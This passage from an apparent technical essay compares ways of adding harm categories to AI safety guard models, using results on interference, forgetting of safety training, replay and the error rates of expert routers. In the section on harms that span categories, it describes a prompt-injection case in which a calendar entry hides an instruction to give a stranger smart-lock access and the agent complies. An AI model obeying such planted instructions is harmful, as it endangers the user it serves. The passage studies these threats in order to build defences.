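| Harassment | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Hate | 0.740 | 0.806 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| Extremism | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
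| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.895 |

The October update greatly improved results in both new categories without a clear loss in the older ones. No older category got worse on the November tests. On the October tests, only extremism did, falling from 0.933 to 0.925 while the other ten older categories improved. OpenAI doesn't say what else the update changed, so the older categories may have improved because of extra training on them.

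GPT-5.1 Thinking's results look more like a trade-off. Its mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684, but ten of the 13 scores fell, most by less than 0.03. One of the ten was emotional reliance, the other new category. OpenAI calls the results comparable overall, with light regressions on harassment, hate and sexual content. OpenAI had also changed how the model sets its thinking time, so outsiders can't tell whether the mental health training caused the declines.

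Recheck results also get harder to interpret as categories are added. Suppose each category's test has a 5% chance of showing a decline when nothing has changed, and that these errors are independent. With 13 categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. With 46 categories, it is 91%. A developer with a long policy therefore needs larger tests as well as more of them.

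### Do larger models have less interference?

Theory gives good reason to expect larger models to cope better with rare categories. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network that learns many tasks through one shared layer. The layer can keep only as many features as it has units, and the best solution keeps those with the highest utility, which is the task's share of the data multiplied by how much the feature matters for the task.

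Suppose fraud makes up 90% of the data and has three features with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, while self-harm makes up 10% and has one feature of strength 1. Multiplying each feature's strength by its harm's share of the data gives utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09 for fraud and 0.1 for self-harm. A layer with two units learns two fraud features and nothing about self-harm. A third unit would learn the self-harm feature, because 0.1 is greater than 0.09. The developer could also cover both harms without a larger model by balancing the data. If each harm made up half, the utilities would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 for fraud and 0.5 for self-harm, so two units would learn one feature for each harm.

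Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Smaller models learned a little from each batch of examples and forgot it before the next. Models also learned a task less well when the same number of examples came in fewer, larger batches. A developer with few examples of a harm category should probably spread them evenly through training.

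The gradients fit this account. On the neurons most involved in the task, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the task's gradient averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and varied widely between batches. In a model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero and varied much less. The wide variation is better evidence than the positive average that updates for ordinary text disturbed the task in the small model. The researchers call the overlap interference, but a positive cosine isn't conflict in the sense used here.

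Other studies make it hard to say that size reduces interference in general:

- *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that positive transfer between visual tasks grew with model size, but negative transfer showed no consistent trend.
- *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found worse interference in a mathematics model with seven billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. Given many attempts at each problem, the larger model could even do worse than the smaller one after reinforcement learning.
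- *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters on three tasks together, and its mathematical reasoning suffered while the other two tasks did not.

None of these studies is about harm categories. The closest safety evidence is the earlier comparison of RouteGuard's experts with single guards. The experts' small lead outside agent safety nearly disappeared in the larger models, but their lead on agent safety stayed large. So I expect a larger model to help with a rare category, but not to remove every kind of interference.

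### Training on new material only

Adding a harm category takes the least compute when the existing model is trained further on the new examples alone, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. The new loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its old behaviour, so if an update weakens its refusals of fraud requests, for example, nothing in the training corrects the damage.

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (December 2024) reports an influential early measurement for safety. Ung, Sun and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on one safety task and one ability task, in both orders. The safety tasks were labelling statements about demographic groups as toxic (ToxiGenQA), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ) and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The ability tasks were school science (ARC) and two sets of common-sense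 questions. The first number in each cell is the drop in safety accuracy, in percentage points, when safety came first. The second is the drop in ability when ability came first.

| Safety task | Paired with ARC | Paired with CommonsenseQA | Paired with CommonsenseQA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 6.87 / 0.10 | 3.98 / −0.05 | 38.05 / 9.29 |
| BBQ | 43.45 / 1.02 | 46.85 / 16.87 | 13.52 / 7.37 |
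| SaFeRDialogues | 3.21 / 0.38 | 0.84 / −0.03 | 4.36 / −1.00 |

In all nine pairs, the model forgot more when safety came first, losing an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8 in the reverse order. Format may explain part of this. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2 both have two possible answers, and after the second task the model's toxicity accuracy was 53%, close to guessing. The model may have mixed up the two tasks' answers rather than forgotten what toxicity is. The experiment also pairs safety tasks with ability tasks, so it can't show whether safety training on malware would make a model forget its safety training on fraud.

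"Biased" in the title refers to unequal losses across groups within a safety task. After training on ToxiGenQA and then an ability task, the model's accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever ability task came second. In the worst case, that group's loss was 10.09 points above the average. A developer who rechecks only one score per harm category could miss a loss like this.

Ung and colleagues traced forgetting to the curvature effect described at the start. When later training moves the parameters by δ, the first task's loss rises by at most about

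½ ρ |δ|²,

where ρ is the sharpest curvature at the minimum that the first task reached. A sharp minimum is one with a large ρ. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much sharper minima than the ability tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. With only six tasks, that figure could easily change. The |δ|² also helps to explain why a higher learning rate on the second task caused more forgetting.

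One suggested remedy is to use the curvature to choose the training order, so that a task with a wide minimum comes first. This is little help to a developer who has to add a new policy after the model has been trained on the old ones. The other is to retrain the model on a small sample of the original safety data after the ability task. As little as 5% of that data, roughly 110 examples for ToxiGenQA or BBQ, nearly restored safety accuracy and only slightly reduced performance on the ability task.

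Later work tries to make the first stage of training harder to undo. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains for a reward that stays high when the model changes slightly, which preserved safety better during later training on general instructions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that small parameter changes made safety collapse in a model trained on the examples with the largest gradients, but not in one trained on examples with moderate gradients.

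The wording of refusals may also matter, according to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Mistral-7B either on fixed refusals or on replies that explained what was wrong with each request, then trained it further on harmless data. In this second stage, the rate of harmful replies rose from 23.9% to 86.5% for the model trained on fixed refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% for the one trained on explanations. The model trained on explanations ended up safer, but most of its advantage existed before the second stage, since the two rates rose by similar amounts (63 and 60 points).

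Their gradient measurements bear more directly on adding harm categories. For the same four harmful prompts, a fixed refusal produced an output-layer gradient about eight times as large as the gradient from a natural reply, and the two gradients were nearly perpendicular. If a developer uses fixed refusals for fraud and individual replies for self-harm, the fraud examples could dominate the early updates even if both categories have the same number of examples.

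*Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) trained small adapters on related tasks one after another, covering mental health, emotion and sentiment classification. The early stages helped later ones, but emotion detection got slightly worse after the sentiment stage. Li and colleagues tested 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks and found that the second task generally lost more performance when the two relied on more of the same components. Freezing those components while training the rest recovered part of the loss. The loss could be smaller between harm categories because they mostly call for the same response.

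### Replaying old examples

Replay means mixing some old examples into the new training data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much is enough for ordinary text. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, and fitted the rise in loss on the original data, apart from a small constant, with

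A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α.

Here D is the amount of new data, N is the model's size, p is the share of old data in the mixture, and A, B, α and β are constants for each kind of text. Larger models forget less, and replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying N by 1 + B·p. For scientific papers, B is 544, so 1% of old data works like making the model 6.4 times larger and cuts this term by about three quarters. The same 1% works like making the model 3.6 times larger for legal texts and 92 times larger for mathematics problems.

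One percent of the training data may not be enough for harm categories, because it would have to cover all of them. With 45 old categories, each would get about 0.02%. Whether larger models forget more or less is also disputed, since Ung and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which larger language models forgot more. Zhang and colleagues argue that mixing in safety examples does not reliably preserve safety.

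The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) reports that models tend to favour new classes over old ones even with replay. A guard model with this bias might label fraud as whatever category the developer added last. One remedy rescales the outputs for old and new classes after training. Another method in the survey, GEM, uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on earlier tasks, which is similar to gradient surgery.

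### New policies without old data

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow a new policy when the developer has no examples. It uses a strong language model to write requests that would violate the policy. A copy of the model being trained reads the policy and acts as the teacher, and the model learns to give similar replies without seeing the policy. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 31.5% to 7.0%, but the score for answering the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 94.4 to 88.8. These results follow a single round of training, so they can't show whether a second policy would weaken the first.

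*LiSA* (2026) avoids retraining the guard model. Instead, it turns reported mistakes into written policies and stores them in a memory that the system consults. Adding policies doesn't change the guard's parameters, but two policies could still give contradictory instructions about the same input.

### How errors add up across experts

Separate experts don't overwrite each other, but their mistakes accumulate. Suppose every expert checks every input, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs that at least one of n experts flags is

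1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 4.9% for 5 experts, 14.0% for 15 and 37.0% for 46. A single guard that judges 15 categories separately has the same problem if a flag in any category blocks the input.

Experts trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, which lowers the total false-alarm rate. The total would be 1% if all 15 always flagged the same harmless inputs, and 15% if no two ever flagged the same one. If half of each expert's false alarms were on harmless inputs that all 15 flag and the other half were independent, the total would be about 7.7%.

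A router reduces false alarms by sending each input to only a few experts, but it can miss harm by not sending an input to the right expert. If it sends 95% of fraud cases to the fraud expert, and the expert catches 90% of the cases it receives, together they catch exactly 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If the 90% is instead the share of all fraud cases the expert would catch if it received every one, the result depends on how often the router and expert miss the same cases. Together they catch 90% if the expert would also have missed every case the router misses, and 85% if they never miss the same case.

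RouteGuard's router also has a null route, which sends an input to no expert. If 98% of harmless inputs take this route, the remaining 2% probably look harmful, so the experts might wrongly flag 30% of them instead of 1%. Even then, only 0.6% of all harmless inputs would be flagged, compared with 14.0% when 15 independent experts check every input. However, if the router sends a harmful input down the null route, no expert checks it.

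Calibration, which means adjusting the experts so that the same score corresponds to the same chance of harm, matters more as the number of experts grows. A score of 0.8 from the fraud expert may correspond to a different chance of harm than 0.8 from the self-harm expert, so a shared threshold could be too strict for one and too lenient for the other. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1% with 15 independent experts, each could wrongly flag only about 0.067% of harmless inputs. Thresholds that strict would miss more harm, and they are hard to set accurately because testing an expert on about 150,000 harmless inputs would produce only 100 false alarms.

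### Harms that span categories

Many GuardZoo conversations violate several categories. In one, a user asks a software agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, each belonging to a different RouteGuard expert.

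If each of the three violations has an independent 85.5% chance of being routed and caught, the system detects at least one 99.7% of the time but finds all three only 62.5% of the time. So a harm that spans categories is easier to block than to label completely. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a single router produces the whole list and one mistaken null route would lose all three labels.

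Each expert's training also depends on the other categories, because Mo and colleagues train it to output nothing for violations that belong to other experts. An expert trained before a new category existed hasn't been trained to ignore violations in that category, and may flag them as belonging to its own. Developers would therefore need to test old experts on the new category, even though those experts' parameters haven't changed.

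### What each design costs

The table shows the estimated resources needed to add 15 categories one at a time, with 1,000 examples each. The estimates are for either a single guard with eight billion parameters or a router of that size with one expert of 0.6 billion parameters per category. Replay uses 5% of the old examples, and the router trains on 20% of all the data after each addition, as in RouteGuard's test.

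| Design | Examples processed in total | Memory at the end | What to recheck after each addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining | 120,000 | 16 GB | Every category |
| Sequence with replay | 20,250 | 16 GB | Every category |
| Experts and router | 39,000 | 34 GB | The router on every category, the new expert, and old experts on the new category |

The figure for experts leaves out the harmless and out-of-category examples they also need. Experts would take less memory as adapters on one shared model. Merging them would save more memory but risk the cancellation described earlier.

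Delay depends on how many inputs need an expert. A router adds a second step only for inputs that it doesn't assign to the null route, so most harmless inputs pass through only one model. Running all 15 small experts on every input would take slightly more computation than running one guard with eight billion parameters, though the experts could run in parallel.

### When each design should scale better

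| Condition | Design it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old data is available and some categories are rare | Joint retraining, with more frequent sampling or a larger model | Measured on artificial tasks in ordinary pretraining, inferred for harms |
| Policies change often and the developer kept some old examples | Sequence with replay | Measured for ordinary text and for safety followed by question answering, inferred for one harm after another |
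| The new harm looks unlike the others, as agent logs do | A separate expert | Measured in one study of guards, without full controls |
| The old training data is gone | A separate expert | Inferred, since RouteGuard's router still needed old examples |
| Most traffic is harmless and false alarms are costly | One guard, or a router with a null route | Inferred from the error arithmetic |
| Many inputs violate several categories and every label matters | One guard | Inferred, since a router can omit a domain |

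A developer could also combine designs, for example by adding a separate expert when a new policy is urgent and then including that expert's training data the next time the main model is retrained.
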